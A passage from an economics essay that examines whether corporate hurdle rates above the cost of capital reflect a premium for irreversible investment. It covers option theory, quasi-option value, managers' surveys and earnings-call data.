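where σ is the volatility of the cost estimate. At a volatility of 40%, the limit is 1.08 times the payoff. The firm should be willing to begin a project that it expects to cost $108 million for a payoff of $100 million, which corresponds to a multiple of about 0.93. It can afford to because it will give up if the estimate gets much worse and carry on if it improves. More uncertainty makes both outcomes more extreme, but the firm only has to live with the good one.

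Crouzet and Eberly think this may help explain why American companies keep up their research spending in recessions, when uncertainty tends to be high. In quarterly data since 1950, the correlation between investment and the ups and downs of the private economy is 0.73 for equipment and structures but only 0.45 for research and development. The pattern fits their model but is not strong evidence for it. Other economists they cite have explained the behaviour of research spending by the cost of adjusting it, or by how much a firm gives up when it does research in good times.

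The argument for acting early depends on the first step being small compared with what it might reveal, and on the firm being free to stop afterwards. If running the trial committed the company to launching the drug, the results would come too late to be useful. McDonald makes a related point about what he calls platform investments, which make later investments possible. A firm that applies a high hurdle rate to them may wait too long, because much of their value comes from those later investments.

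### Quasi-option value

Quasi-option value, the value of what people can learn by postponing an irreversible choice, developed separately from the theory of corporate investment. Arrow and Fisher published the central idea in 1974, as did Henry.

Economists have disagreed about whether Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the same as quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ. Quasi-option value is the gain from expecting new information, for someone who is going to postpone the choice anyway. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the gain from being able to postpone, compared with having to act now or never.

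One of Traeger's examples has two periods. A project costs $1 million and is equally likely to bring benefits of $4 million or nothing. By the second period, everyone will know which. Suppose that postponing the project by one period reduces the present value of its costs and benefits to 90% of what they would have been. There are three plans to compare:

- Acting now is worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 = $1 million.
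- Postponing and then going ahead without using any new information is worth 0.9 × 1 = $0.9 million.
- Postponing and then going ahead only if the news is good is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) = $1.35 million.

The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two plans, $1.35 million − $0.9 million, or $450,000. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the difference between the best plan and acting now, $1.35 million − $1 million, or $350,000. The two values differ by the $100,000 cost of delay, which only Dixit and Pindyck's measure subtracts.

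Used correctly, both measures lead to the right decision, which is to wait. If postponement reduced present values to 60% instead, the quasi-option value would still be $300,000, but waiting would be worth only $900,000. It would then be better to act now, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value would be zero. So information can have value and still not be worth waiting for. Traeger's rule is to act at once only if the net present value is greater than the quasi-option value plus the simple option value, which is the value of being able to do the project later without learning anything.

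Authors do not use these names consistently. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate commitments. When waiting is the best choice, this equals Traeger's formula for Dixit and Pindyck's value.

By Traeger's distinction, less than a tenth of the irreversibility premium in Pindyck's version of the factory example is the value of information. The premium is $458, the gap between the factory's value of $1,100 and $642, the highest cost at which the firm should build at once. If the firm waited a year and then built regardless of the price, the plan would be worth (1,100 − 642) / 1.1, or $416. Learning the price first, and not building if it has fallen, adds only $42. The rest exists because the firm could have almost as good a factory next year. A decision-maker without that assurance would have no reason to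 require that part of the premium.

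## Surveys: the returns managers say they require

The theory of the option to wait can justify almost any premium, depending on the inputs. Getting a figure from business practice therefore requires knowing what returns firms actually require. Economists have usually had to ask managers for these hurdle rates because financial databases do not record them. The typical answer has been around 15% since the 1980s. It is less clear what to compare that figure with, and even less clear why managers chose it.

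### Forty years of answers

In September 1985, the economist Lawrence Summers wrote to the chief financial officers of the top 200 companies in the Fortune 500. *Investment Incentives and the Discounting of Depreciation Allowances* (Summers 1987) reports 95 usable replies, with a median discount rate of 15% and a mean of 17%. Both rates are nominal, so they include expected inflation.

A firm that buys a machine can deduct the cost from its taxable income over several years, and Summers wanted to know how heavily firms discounted these future deductions. His table labels the rates as ones for depreciation allowances, but most of them are ordinary hurdle rates. The third question on his form asked for the hurdle rate on new projects, depreciation came up only in the next two questions, and 94% of the firms said they discounted every part of a project's cash flow at the same rate.

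Summers thought the firms were making a mistake. He argued that they should discount tax deductions at no more than about 5%, because the deductions are nearly certain. A tax saving of $100 due in five years is worth $78 today at 5%, but only $50 at 15%. The firms seem to have applied one rate to everything, regardless of risk.

In the autumn of 1990, Poterba and Summers surveyed the chief executives of the Fortune 1,000 about their hurdle rates (*A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, 1995). The average rate was 12.2% after inflation, distinctly higher than the average return shareholders had earned over the previous half-century and much higher than the return on debt. According to Jagannathan and colleagues, about two thirds of the 228 respondents had given nominal rates, which Poterba and Summers converted by assuming 5% inflation. At that inflation rate, the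 average is about 17.8% in nominal terms.

Meier and Tarhan surveyed companies in October 2003 for *Corporate Investment Decision Practices And the Hurdle Rate Premium Puzzle*. They wrote to 4,600 finance chiefs and received replies from 127 companies, a response rate below 3%. They asked for the rate the firm used to discount a typical project. They say they avoided the term "cost of capital" because people who answer surveys tend to say what they think the researchers expect. The mean rate was 14.8% and the median 15%, both nominal, and answers ranged from 5% to 40%.

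After inflation, the 2003 mean is 12.3%, almost exactly the 1990 figure, and Jagannathan and colleagues conclude that real hurdle rates had hardly changed. But they estimate the 1990 median at 10% real, or 15.5% nominal, so the median rose by more than two points in real terms between the two surveys while staying about the same in nominal terms. In slides for *Sticky Discount Rates*, their paper on earnings calls, Fukui, Gormsen and Huber warn against comparing survey averages over time at all, because the surveys recorded different kinds of rate from different sets of firms.

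Duke University also surveys finance chiefs regularly. Its 2017 survey found a median hurdle rate of 12% against a cost of capital of 9.8%. In March 2019 the average hurdle rate was 15% and the average cost of capital was 9%. All four figures are presumably nominal. The 2019 hurdle rate may be higher partly because it is a mean, which a few firms with very high rates can raise without affecting the median.

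The newest survey makes the wedge between hurdle rates and the cost of capital look less universal. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a body for corporate treasury and finance staff, received answers from 295 practitioners. AFP (2026) reports that 62% of organisations use their calculated cost of capital as the standard hurdle rate, and 38% set the hurdle higher.

That 62% may overstate how many firms require only the return their investors require. In the 2003 survey, 72% of the firms that explained their hurdle rate said it was their weighted average cost of capital. Yet when the researchers calculated each firm's cost of capital from market data, hurdle rates were well above it. A firm that overestimates what its investors require can truthfully say that it uses its cost of capital and still demand a premium.

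| Survey | Respondents | Hurdle rate | Cost of capital | Hurdle rate ÷ cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers, 1985 | 95 large US firms | Median 15%, mean 17% (nominal) | No figure | – |
| Poterba and Summers, 1990 | 228 US chief executives | Mean 12.2% (real) | No single figure | – |
| October 2003, Meier and Tarhan's calculation | 127 US finance chiefs | Mean 14.8% (nominal) | About 5 points lower | About 1.5 |
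| October 2003, Jagannathan and colleagues' calculation | Same survey | Mean 14.8% (nominal) | About half the hurdle rate | About 2 |
| Duke, 2017 | Finance chiefs | Median 12% | 9.8% | 1.2 |
| Duke, 2019 | Finance chiefs | Mean 15% | 9% | 1.7 |
| AFP, 2026 | 295 practitioners | Equal to cost of capital for 62%, higher for 38% | No figure | 1 for the 62% |

### From the ratios to a premium

The 2003 survey appears twice in the table because estimates of the cost of capital depend heavily on the equity premium, the extra return that shareholders require over safe government bonds. Ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 4.3% at the time. For a firm with no debt whose shares are as risky as the market as a whole, the cost of capital is that yield plus the equity premium. With the 3.8% premium that Jagannathan and colleagues inferred from the survey itself, the firm's cost of capital is 8.1%, and a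 15% hurdle rate is 1.9 times as high. With the historical premium of 6.6%, its cost of capital is 10.9% and the ratio falls to 1.4.

Inflation also affects the ratio of the hurdle rate to the cost of capital. With a hurdle rate of 15% and a cost of capital of 9%, the ratio is 1.7. If expected inflation is 2%, the real rates are about 12.7% and 6.9%, and their ratio is 1.9. The difference between the two rates is about 6 points in both cases.

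A more serious mistake is to read a hurdle rate of twice the cost of capital as an option multiple of two, which would mean that a project must be worth twice its cost before the firm invests. The two are equivalent only if the project lasts forever and its receipts do not grow. The typical project in the 2003 survey lasted 6.8 years. Suppose a project brings in the same amount every year for seven years, and the firm has a 15% hurdle rate and a 7.5% cost of capital. Each dollar of yearly income is worth $4.16 at the hurdle rate and $5.30 at the cost of capital, so the firm will invest once the project is worth 5.30 / 4.16 = 1.27 times its cost. With a 10% cost of capital, which is closer to Meier and Tarhan's estimate, the multiple is 1.17.

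So even if irreversibility explained the whole gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital, the typical firm in this survey would require a premium of roughly 17% to 27% of the project's cost, far less than the 100% in the textbook cases. For projects of ordinary length, hurdle rates of about twice the cost of capital have little to do with required benefits of about twice the cost, though these are the two facts that make the calibration argument attractive.

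### Hurdle rates below the cost of capital

Averages also hide the many businesses whose hurdle rate is equal to or below their cost of capital. Driver and Temple (2004), in *Shareholder Value or Competitive Advantage?*, used records from 1972 to 1992 on the divisions of large companies, mostly American. Each division reported a discount rate, defined as its opportunity cost of capital, and a separate rate to charge on additional investment, which Driver and Temple treat as the hurdle rate. Of the 2,382 divisions that gave both, 1,425 reported roughly equal rates, 452 reported a higher hurdle rate, and 505 reported a lower one. The average hurdle rate was 11.5%, slightly below the average discount rate of 11.7%.

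A firm might accept less than its cost of capital because its managers want a bigger company, even if that reduces profits, or for a good reason, such as gaining an early foothold in a new market. Driver and Temple found some support for both explanations. Divisions with more cash flow were more likely to have a low hurdle rate, except among those with the most cash. Divisions that sold many new products were also more likely to have a low rate, but they were more likely to have a high one too, which Driver and Temple attribute to differences between managers and to closer monitoring by head office.

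They also looked for the effect of irreversibility. In option theory, a firm with sunk costs should require a higher return when its market is volatile. Divisions in more volatile industries were more likely to have high hurdle rates, but the effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in industry volatility from the average raised the chance of a hurdle rate above the discount rate by about 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of one below it by about 3.5 points.

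Driver and Temple also found that divisions that had recently faced a major new competitor were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a hurdle rate above their discount rate. This fits the theory of the previous section if competition makes the option to wait less valuable, although they explain it as a response by firms that had been holding back investment.

But the results for capital-intensive divisions count against the option explanation. Plants and heavy equipment are probably harder to resell than most of what a business buys, so these divisions should have had the highest hurdle rates if irreversibility were the main cause. Instead, greater capital intensity made a division more likely to have a hurdle rate below its discount rate, and had no detectable effect on whether it had one above. Capital intensity is a poor measure of irreversibility, and the paper includes it as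 a barrier to entry. Even so, volatility matters to the option explanation only because the money is sunk, and the paper has no direct measure of whether it is.

### One survey, two explanations

The 2003 survey has had the most influence on how economists explain the wedge. Most of the firms had identified themselves, which allowed the researchers to match answers with accounts and share prices. In their 2011 paper, Jagannathan and colleagues could do this fully for 73 firms. They fitted the equation

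hurdle rate = a + cost of capital + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅

where the five x's are characteristics that should make it more valuable to wait for better opportunities. These are the firm's cash as a share of its assets, its industry's past share returns, how closely shares in the industry follow the stock market, the firm's sales growth per employee, and its financial health.

The cost of capital alone explained about 10% of the variation in hurdle rates, and the five characteristics alone explained about 35%. Together they explained 45%. Firms that held 10 percentage points more of their assets as cash had hurdle rates about 1.2 points higher. Firms that grew fast relative to their workforce also had higher rates. In industries where the market explained 10 percentage points less of the movement in share prices, hurdle rates were about 3.7 points higher.

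The paper credits McDonald and Siegel with the idea of an option to wait, but the firms it describes wait for a different project, because they have too few managers and other staff to take on every good one.

Five years later, the same three authors and David Matsa made the shortage of people their main explanation. In *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) argue that firms with plenty of money but too few qualified managers or workers turn down profitable projects to be ready for better ones. Their evidence is still the 2003 survey. Mante's (2017) summary of the article, also titled *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, gives the mean hurdle rate as 15.1%, about twice the cost of capital.

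The change is mostly in emphasis. The 2011 account already included scarce staff, and firms in the 2016 account are still waiting for something better. But a reader of only the 2011 summary could easily conclude that firms were demanding a premium for irreversibility, and the 2016 summary makes that conclusion much harder to draw.

The 35% is also weaker evidence than it seems. Estimates of how risky a firm's shares are tend to be noisy, and noise would make the cost of capital look less important than it is. The five characteristics can also stand for other things. The 2011 paper treats shares that do not follow the market as a sign that future projects will vary widely in quality, which makes it worthwhile to be selective. The authors concede in a footnote that managers might instead be adding a margin for risks specific to the firm, and Jagannathan and colleagues in 2016 present this as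 something firms appear to do. The standard theory of irreversible investment also predicts higher hurdle rates where there is more risk, so the same correlation fits at least three explanations.

### Waiting for a better project and waiting to learn

Suppose a firm has one engineering team. Project A would cost $100 million and is certain to be worth $110 million, but it would occupy the team for two years. Next year the firm has an even chance of being offered project B, which would be worth $40 million more than it costs. At an interest rate of 10%, the chance of doing B is worth 0.5 × 40 / 1.1, or about $18 million today. A would gain only $10 million, so the firm should turn it down. It should accept A only if A is worth at least $118 million, or 1.18 times its cost.

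This resembles an option multiple, except that the firm has nothing to learn about project A. In the widget example, the firm waits to see the price and, if it is favorable, builds the factory it was already considering. Here the firm may never build A.

The remedies differ as well. If the engineering firm hired a second team, it could do both projects and would no longer need a premium on A, even though A would be just as irreversible as before. The widget firm is worried that the price will fall, so a second team wouldn't help it, but a guaranteed price or a buyer for the factory would.

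Irreversibility does affect the engineering firm's choice. If the firm could take the team off A without loss when B came along, it should start A now. But it cannot get back the engineers' time, whose value depends on what else they could be doing. The premium is therefore high for a firm with excellent prospects and few engineers, and zero for a firm with engineers to spare. Neither figure applies to a government deciding whether to clear a forest, unless clearing it would use up something the government needed for a better plan.

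### Other reasons for a high hurdle rate

A firm might set a high hurdle rate to correct for optimistic forecasts. This can work, but the same rate corrects for much more exaggeration in a long project than in a short one.

Jagannathan and colleagues reject this explanation because the constant in their equation, a, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that if all firms were adding a few points to offset optimism, the constant would include that addition. But the estimate is 1.4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, so even an addition of 5 points would be within the usual margin of error. The constant would also miss a correction that varied between firms. Fast-growing firms may well make the most optimistic forecasts, in which case the correction would appear in the equation as an effect of growth.

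Firms have other ways to handle forecasts they distrust. AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents look at pessimistic scenarios, 52% build cushions into their projections, and 48% raise the hurdle rate to reflect risk. These shares total 163%, so many firms must use more than one method, and some may be counting the same risk twice. One finance leader told AFP that it was better to put risks into the cash flows, where everyone could see them, than to combine them in a single rate.

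Head office may also use the hurdle rate to control the rest of the company. Fukui, Gormsen and Huber (2024), in *Sticky Discount Rates*, suggest that a fixed rate may prevent power struggles between divisions and stop managers from expanding for the sake of it. They estimate that keeping the rate fixed costs a firm about 5% of its value, and point out that internal conflicts can cost more. In their slides, they report that the firms that changed their rates least frequently tended to have several divisions and to mention competition less. However, this is evidence about why hurdle rates rarely change, and a rate could be fixed without being high.

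Bargaining could explain why firms would want a hurdle rate to be both high and rigid. *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* (Barry, Carlin and colleagues, 2024) links high hurdle rates to negotiations that firms delegate to managers. Suppose a manager is negotiating the price of a machine that will bring in $1,200 after one year. With an 8% cost of capital, the firm would gain from any price below $1,111. If the manager has to meet a 15% hurdle rate, the highest acceptable price is $1,043, and a supplier who knows this may settle for less. The firm saves up to $68, but loses the deal if the supplier cannot go that low. The tactic only works if the supplier believes that the firm will not relax the rate. One executive told Duke's researchers that the hurdle rate was "sacred" in her company, though she explained that it gave mid-level employees a clear standard.

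Shortage of money is a more traditional explanation. A firm that cannot borrow or sell shares has to turn down some projects worth funding. The 2003 data give this explanation little support. Mante reports that the firms with the largest premiums generally held plenty of cash, while firms short of finance had hurdle rates closer to their cost of capital. Small firms usually find it harder to raise money, yet Jagannathan and colleagues found no link between hurdle rates and a measure of how much a firm's shares behave like those of small companies. However, the 2011 paper suggests that a firm may hold cash because it fears investors will be unwilling to provide more later, so a large cash balance does not rule out worries about finance.

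Managers may also just be cautious. If a firm's cost of capital is 9% and it only approves projects that promise 15%, a project that earns 11% is a disappointment but not a failure, and nobody has to explain why the firm approved it or consider shutting it down. This caution is close to a premium for irreversibility, since it is greatest when a decision is hard to undo. However, the manager is partly trying to avoid personal embarrassment, which has no obvious counterpart in the project's value.

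Hurdle rates also persist out of habit. About 60% of North American firms in the Duke survey had changed theirs at most once in the previous ten years. One firm kept its rate at 17% for decades before cutting it to 13% in 2015. Across surveys, average hurdle rates moved by only two or three percentage points over 35 years, while market interest rates fell by about ten.

The option to wait does not explain well why hurdle rates would stay unchanged when interest rates fall. In McDonald's example with an interest rate of 8%, a discount rate of 12%, no growth and 30% volatility, the best hurdle rate is 19.6%. If both rates fall by 5 points, the same formula gives 12.9%, so the hurdle rate should fall by almost 7 points, more than the cost of capital does. If rates fall only because people expect less inflation, the nominal hurdle rate should still fall by about as much as inflation. An unchanged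 hurdle rate would still be right only if volatility had risen a great deal.

### Asking managers for their reasons

Some of Duke's respondents said they set hurdle rates above the cost of capital because funds or management time were limited, or because they wanted to take only the best projects, leave a margin for error, cover risks the calculation had missed, or favour projects that pay back quickly. In 2017, only about one firm in five said it accepted every project that cleared the hurdle. The rest use the hurdle rate as one test among several, and may require a higher return than they report.

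Those reasons do not include the money being unrecoverable or the chance that the firm might learn something by waiting. A manager who leaves a margin for error may still have irreversibility in mind, since errors matter more when they are permanent. A survey also cannot refute McDonald's suggestion that managers copy rules that seem to work, because managers may not know why the rules they use have survived.

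Summers was sceptical of such arguments. He accepted that it is often useful for economists to assume that people act as if they were maximising something, even when those people would deny it. But he thought that competition put little pressure on firms to discount correctly, and that managers adopt formal budgeting methods because they do not trust their intuitions. He saw no reason to suppose that managers unconsciously get the right answer when the formal method gives the wrong one.

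Surveys are better evidence of what firms do than of why they do it, and even the evidence of what firms do depends on who replies. The firms that answered in 2003 were larger than those that did not, with median assets of $524 million against $158 million. Managers asked about their motives may also give respectable answers, since it is easier to write that the firm is short of managers than that they do not believe their own forecasts. A more revealing survey would ask managers for two hurdle rates, one for a machine that the firm could resell at full price and one for an identical machine that nobody else would buy. The difference between the two rates would be much closer to a premium for irreversibility, because the forecasts, staff and office politics would be the same in both cases.

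## Earnings calls: how much of the gap could reflect irreversibility

Most surveys ask a firm for its hurdle rate only once, so they cannot track the rate as conditions change. Executives also mention hurdle rates on the regular conference calls where listed companies answer questions from analysts and investors. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, used two decades of these calls to track individual firms' rates over time. This let them correct a large distortion in the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital, and then test whether irreversibility is related to the remaining gap.

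They downloaded about 400,000 transcripts from 2002 to 2021 and searched for paragraphs that contained both a percentage and a term such as "hurdle rate" or "cost of capital". Research assistants read the resulting 74,000 paragraphs over about two and a half years, with at least two people reading each one. The reading would have been hard to automate. The abbreviation OCC, for example, can mean the opportunity cost of capital, but on these calls it more often means old corrugated cardboard.

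The readers recorded a hurdle rate only if a manager stated it as a rule. On an earnings call in early 2014, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 or 9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%, so the readers recorded 9.25% and 15%. Intuit had said earlier in the call that it only invested in opportunities yielding at least 15%, but that remark alone would have been too vague to count.

The readers collected 2,728 hurdle rates from 1,284 firms. These averaged 15.7%, which is close to what surveys find. The readers also collected 2,673 figures for firms' perceived cost of capital, which averaged 8.4%. The gap is a little over 7 percentage points.

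Executives have reason to state these rates accurately, since analysts can check them against later results and lawyers can use them as evidence. The rates also predict investment. When a firm's hurdle rate rises by one percentage point, its net investment over the next year falls by about 0.8% of its capital.

In *Corporate Discount Rates*, a conference discussion of an earlier draft with the same title, Loualiche (2023) was not convinced that this link means much. A hurdle rate may be whatever rate justifies the investments a manager has already chosen, in which case it moves with investment almost by definition. Gormsen and Huber answer that even a rate worked out afterwards would measure how willing the firm was to invest. That seems good enough for measuring the size of the wedge, but it also means that a manager who turns down projects for any reason could report a high hurdle rate.

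### The overhead correction

Suppose a retail chain can open a shop for $1 million. The shop will earn $157,000 a year forever after paying for staff, stock and rent, a return of 15.7%. But head office also has to plan, administer and advertise the shop. If that costs $42,000 a year, the chain earns $115,000, or 11.5%. A company that ignores head-office costs and demands 15.7% is therefore as strict as one that includes them and demands 11.5%.

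Under the textbook method, firms include these overhead costs in a project's cash flows. On the calls, many firms said they leave some of them out and set a higher hurdle rate to compensate. Gormsen and Huber could be certain in only 15% of cases that a firm had counted all its overhead. The average hurdle rate in those cases was 11.5%, which implies an average of about 16.4% for the rest. The wedge between the hurdle rate and the perceived cost of capital of 8.4% is therefore about 3 points when all overhead is counted, compared with about 7 points overall.

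The size of the correction is plausible. Overhead at listed American companies equals 30.7% of their invested capital, so a firm that left out only a seventh of it would need to raise its hurdle rate by about 4 points. The correction also puts the hurdle rate below the average return firms earn, where it should normally be. American firms earned an average of 13.5% on invested capital over the period, which is less than the uncorrected hurdle rate of 15.7% but more than the corrected rate of 11.5%.

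It does assume that the other 85% would also report about 11.5% if they counted all their overhead. They might not, because firms that follow the textbook on overhead may also follow it in other ways, and so keep their hurdle rates closer to their cost of capital. *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber 2025), a later summary of their research, also puts the average gap at 3 points. By then their database had grown to 7,000 observations.

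More than half of the original gap therefore seems to come from bookkeeping rather than caution. Surveys probably have the same problem. According to Gormsen and Huber, the rates Poterba and Summers collected in 1990 came from company divisions and mostly left out overhead.

### Converting the wedge into a multiple

We can turn the wedge into a multiple for projects of different lengths and growth rates by taking a project that just clears the hurdle and discounting its receipts at the cost of capital.

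Suppose a machine costs $1,000 and brings in the same amount at the end of each of the next ten years. At the 11.5% hurdle rate, $1 a year for ten years is worth

(1 − 1.115⁻¹⁰) / 0.115 = 5.768

so the machine must bring in 1,000 / 5.768 = $173.40 a year to be approved. At a cost of capital of 8.43%, $1 a year for ten years is worth

(1 − 1.0843⁻¹⁰) / 0.0843 = 6.582

and the machine's receipts are worth 173.40 × 6.582 = $1,141. The firm is asking for benefits of 1.14 times the cost.

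The table repeats this calculation for other kinds of projects. Its last column uses figures that Huber supplied to the Oxford economist Adrian Wood for a critique published in July 2026. *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered* (Wood 2026) reports that the median wedge among firms that count all their overhead is only 2 points.

| Project | Hurdle rate 15.7% (as reported) | Hurdle rate 11.5% (all overhead counted) | Hurdle rate 10.43% (median wedge of 2 points) |
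|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Ten years, level receipts | 1.35 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Forever, level receipts | 1.86 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Forever, receipts growing at 2% a year | 2.13 | 1.48 | 1.31 |

The familiar factor of two appears only in the column for reported rates, for projects that last forever. That column overstates the premium for most firms, because it compares receipts before overhead with a cost of capital that has to be earned after overhead. Once the cash flows include all overhead, a firm requires an ordinary ten-year project to be worth about 14% more than it costs. Few firms require much more. Wood gives the 95th percentile of the wedge as 5 percentage points, which would mean a multiple of 1.23 for the ten-year project and 1.59 for one that pays a level amount forever.

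The 3-point gap is also mostly a comparison of some firms' hurdle rates with other firms' costs of capital. Managers rarely mention both rates on the same call, and Gormsen and Huber had only 257 observations when they compared the two rates for the same firm in the same quarter. The difference in firms may be why the gap is larger than the median in Wood's figures, although a few firms with very wide wedges would also pull an average above the median.

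One could recover the factor of two by using a lower cost of capital. In one calculation, Gormsen and Huber take 5.5% as the average return that investors actually require. A hurdle rate of 11.5% is 2.09 times that, so a project that pays the same amount every year forever would have to be worth about twice its cost. But about half of the 6-point gap exists because managers think investors require more than they do. A manager who believes the cost of capital is 8.4% and requires 11.5% is deliberately adding only about 3 points. The managers' belief is itself puzzling, since Gormsen and Huber found in *Firms' Perceived Cost of Capital* that measures based on market prices explain little of the variation in what firms think their capital costs.

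If other causes also push hurdle rates up, each multiple in the table is an upper limit on the part due to irreversibility. For example, if irreversibility accounted for a third of the 3-point wedge, the premium on the ten-year project would be about 5% of its cost. The limit could be too low if something else was pushing hurdle rates down, such as managers wanting their company to grow regardless of returns. Irreversibility might then add more than 3 points, with some of that offset by the other cause. But most of the causes researchers have proposed push hurdle rates up.

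### Why the wedge grew

In the United States, the average wedge grew by about 2.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2021. The perceived cost of capital fell over this period, particularly after 2010, and hurdle rates did not fall as much.

Firms appear to have known that their capital was getting cheaper. About 70% reported a different cost of capital when Gormsen and Huber observed them again within two years, but only 17% reported a different hurdle rate. After three or four years, only a third of hurdle rates had changed. The next table shows how much of a change in the cost of capital firms had passed on to their hurdle rates after different periods.

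| Time between observations | Change in hurdle rate per 1-point change in cost of capital |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | About 0 |
| 3–4 years | About 0.25 points |
| 12 years or more | About 0.6 points |

Gormsen and Huber simulated firms that adjusted this slowly and found that the delay alone could account for more than half the growth in the wedge. If the cost of capital stayed at its 2021 level, the average wedge would take up to 20 years to return to its 2002 level. So more than 1.25 points of the 2021 wedge may have been left over from a time when capital was more expensive. This part would be hard to call a premium for irreversibility, since nobody seems to have chosen it with a particular project in mind.

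Inflation has a similar effect. Gormsen and Huber report that firms with especially rigid hurdle rates invest more when they expect higher inflation. Their stated rate stays the same, so the real return they require falls. A firm that had calculated a premium for irreversibility would have no obvious reason to accept a smaller one because it expected higher inflation.

The wedge also grew much more at firms with market power, meaning the ability to charge well above cost. Firms with high markups in 2000–2002 kept their hurdle rates roughly stable over the next two decades, while firms with low markups cut theirs. When initial market power was one standard deviation higher, the wedge grew by about 1.6 points more over 19 years. This estimate narrowly misses significance at the 5% level, but the result is significant with either of two other measures of market power that Gormsen and Huber use.

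Their explanation is that managers like high, stable hurdle rates because they think investors see such rates as a sign of discipline. Turning down profitable projects costs money, so only a firm with few rivals can afford to do it for long.

The option to wait is worth more to a firm with few rivals, so it could also explain why wedges are wider at firms with market power. It explains less well why wedges grew, because in McDonald's example a fall in interest rates and the cost of capital should narrow the wedge. Projects would have had to become riskier or harder to undo to offset this. Gormsen and Huber note that indices of political risk and policy uncertainty have generally risen since 2010, so greater risk may have played a part, but they found no clear evidence that riskier firms had raised their hurdle rates more than others over the two decades.

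### Managers' reasons and a dispute about finance

On 123 of the calls, a manager explained why the firm's hurdle rate was above its cost of capital or why the firm had not lowered it. On 59% of these calls, the manager said that a high or stable rate creates value. The finance chief of Ball Corporation, which makes drinks cans, said in 2015 that people sometimes asked why the company kept a 9% hurdle rate when its cost of capital was below 6%. He replied that investors only start getting paid once returns exceed the cost of capital. This is true, but a project that earns 7% would also exceed Ball's cost of capital.

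Risk was the second most common reason, at 33%. Any concern about irreversibility most likely falls in this group, which also covers much else. The finance chief of Halyard Health, a medical supplies company, said the company added "a little bit" for risk in its portfolio and in execution. The addition could reflect mistakes that are hard to reverse, or just projects that tend to go worse than planned.

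Other managers cited limited funds. In 2016, the finance chief of the pipeline company Kinder Morgan said its hurdle rate was 15% because it wanted to pay for its investments and dividend out of its own cash flow. Wood believes that many more firms are in this position than admit it.

In Wood's theory, a firm can borrow only so much before its debt becomes dangerous, its shareholders dislike new share issues, and they expect regular dividends. The firm therefore has to pay for most of its growth from profits. The lowest profit margin (profit as a share of sales) at which it can afford a given growth rate is

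margin = growth rate × k × (1 + f − x) / e

where k is the investment needed for each extra dollar of yearly sales, x is the share of investment that the firm can fund from outside, f is what it must add to its cash reserves for each dollar invested, and e is the share of profits it can keep.

Suppose k is 2, x is 0.3, f is 0.1 and e is 0.5. To grow by 5% a year, the firm needs a margin of 0.05 × 2 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 16%. To grow by 8%, it needs 25.6%. If competition would limit its margin to 20% at 8% growth, the firm cannot pay for that growth, however profitable the extra projects would be. It has to rank its projects and fund them in order until the money runs out, so its hurdle rate is the return on the last project it can afford.

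This theory would explain why hurdle rates adjust slowly. A fall in interest rates helps such a firm mainly as it replaces its old long-term debt, which can take ten years or more. The theory also fits the evidence from the 2003 survey that firms with wide wedges often hold plenty of cash, because in Wood's model a firm that needs a large cash reserve has less left to invest.

Wood disagrees with Gormsen and Huber about whether hurdle rates should be lowered. If wedges are mostly mistakes that market power lets firms get away with, lowering hurdle rates would lead to more good investment. Wood thinks it would push sound companies into financial trouble. Wood also doubts the evidence about market power, because firms with high profit margins may just be unusually productive.

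Neither side has shown that its explanation covers most of the wedge. Gormsen and Huber found that a one-standard-deviation increase in market power goes with a wedge about 0.9 points wider. The figure is about 1.3 points for risk and 0.7 points for financial constraints. Wood points out that the three together explain less than a tenth of the differences in the wedge between firms. But Wood has not tested the rival theory on the same data, which legal restrictions keep from other researchers. Wood also suggests that finance chiefs keep quiet about their firms' limits so as not to alarm investors, in which case asking them will not settle which explanation is right.

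The bargaining explanation has also gained support. Barry and colleagues report that nearly 80% of finance chiefs in surveys use an elevated hurdle rate. The version of their paper due to appear in the *Journal of Financial Economics* also uses data on mergers and investment outcomes, according to *How Do Firms Actually Use Hurdle Rates?*, an article from Rice Business, where three of them teach. They find that high hurdle rates often increase the firm's share of the gains from a deal. A gap that exists for this reason would be useful even if the firm could resell everything it bought.

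### A direct test of irreversibility

The theory of the option to wait predicts that when uncertainty rises, firms will raise their hurdle rates more if their assets are hard to resell. Most of these rival explanations do not predict this. A trucking company that can sell its trucks has less reason to wait for news than a pipeline company that cannot sell its pipes.

Gormsen and Huber tested this with 872 observations. They measured risk by the volatility of a firm's shares implied by option prices, and irreversibility by an index of how hard it would be to put the firm's assets to other uses. Their estimate was

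wedge = a constant for each firm + 7.67 × risk + 24.2 × risk × irreversibility

The key estimate, 24.2, is positive, so wedges rise more with risk at firms whose assets are harder to resell. Its standard error is 10.9, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3 to 46. The effect is probably real, but it could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

Suppose volatility rises by 10 percentage points at two firms, and one scores 0.1 higher on the irreversibility index. If the equation measures volatility as a fraction, so that 10 points is 0.1, the higher-scoring firm's wedge should rise by about 0.24 points more than the other's (0.1 × 0.1 × 24.2). The 95% range for this difference is about 0.03 to 0.46 points.

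The result is weaker for hurdle rates themselves. When the hurdle rate replaces the wedge, the coefficient falls by 6.1 to 18.1, with a standard error of 10.6, and is not significant at the 5% level. The wedge is the hurdle rate minus an estimate of the firm's perceived cost of capital, so about a quarter of the measured effect arises because that estimate moved differently at firms with hard-to-resell assets, rather than because those firms raised their hurdle rates.

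Limits on borrowing could also produce this pattern. Lenders recover less from a bankrupt firm if nobody else can use its assets, so when risk rises they may be quicker to stop lending to firms with such assets. Those firms would then have less to invest and would raise their hurdle rates, even if they saw no value in waiting.

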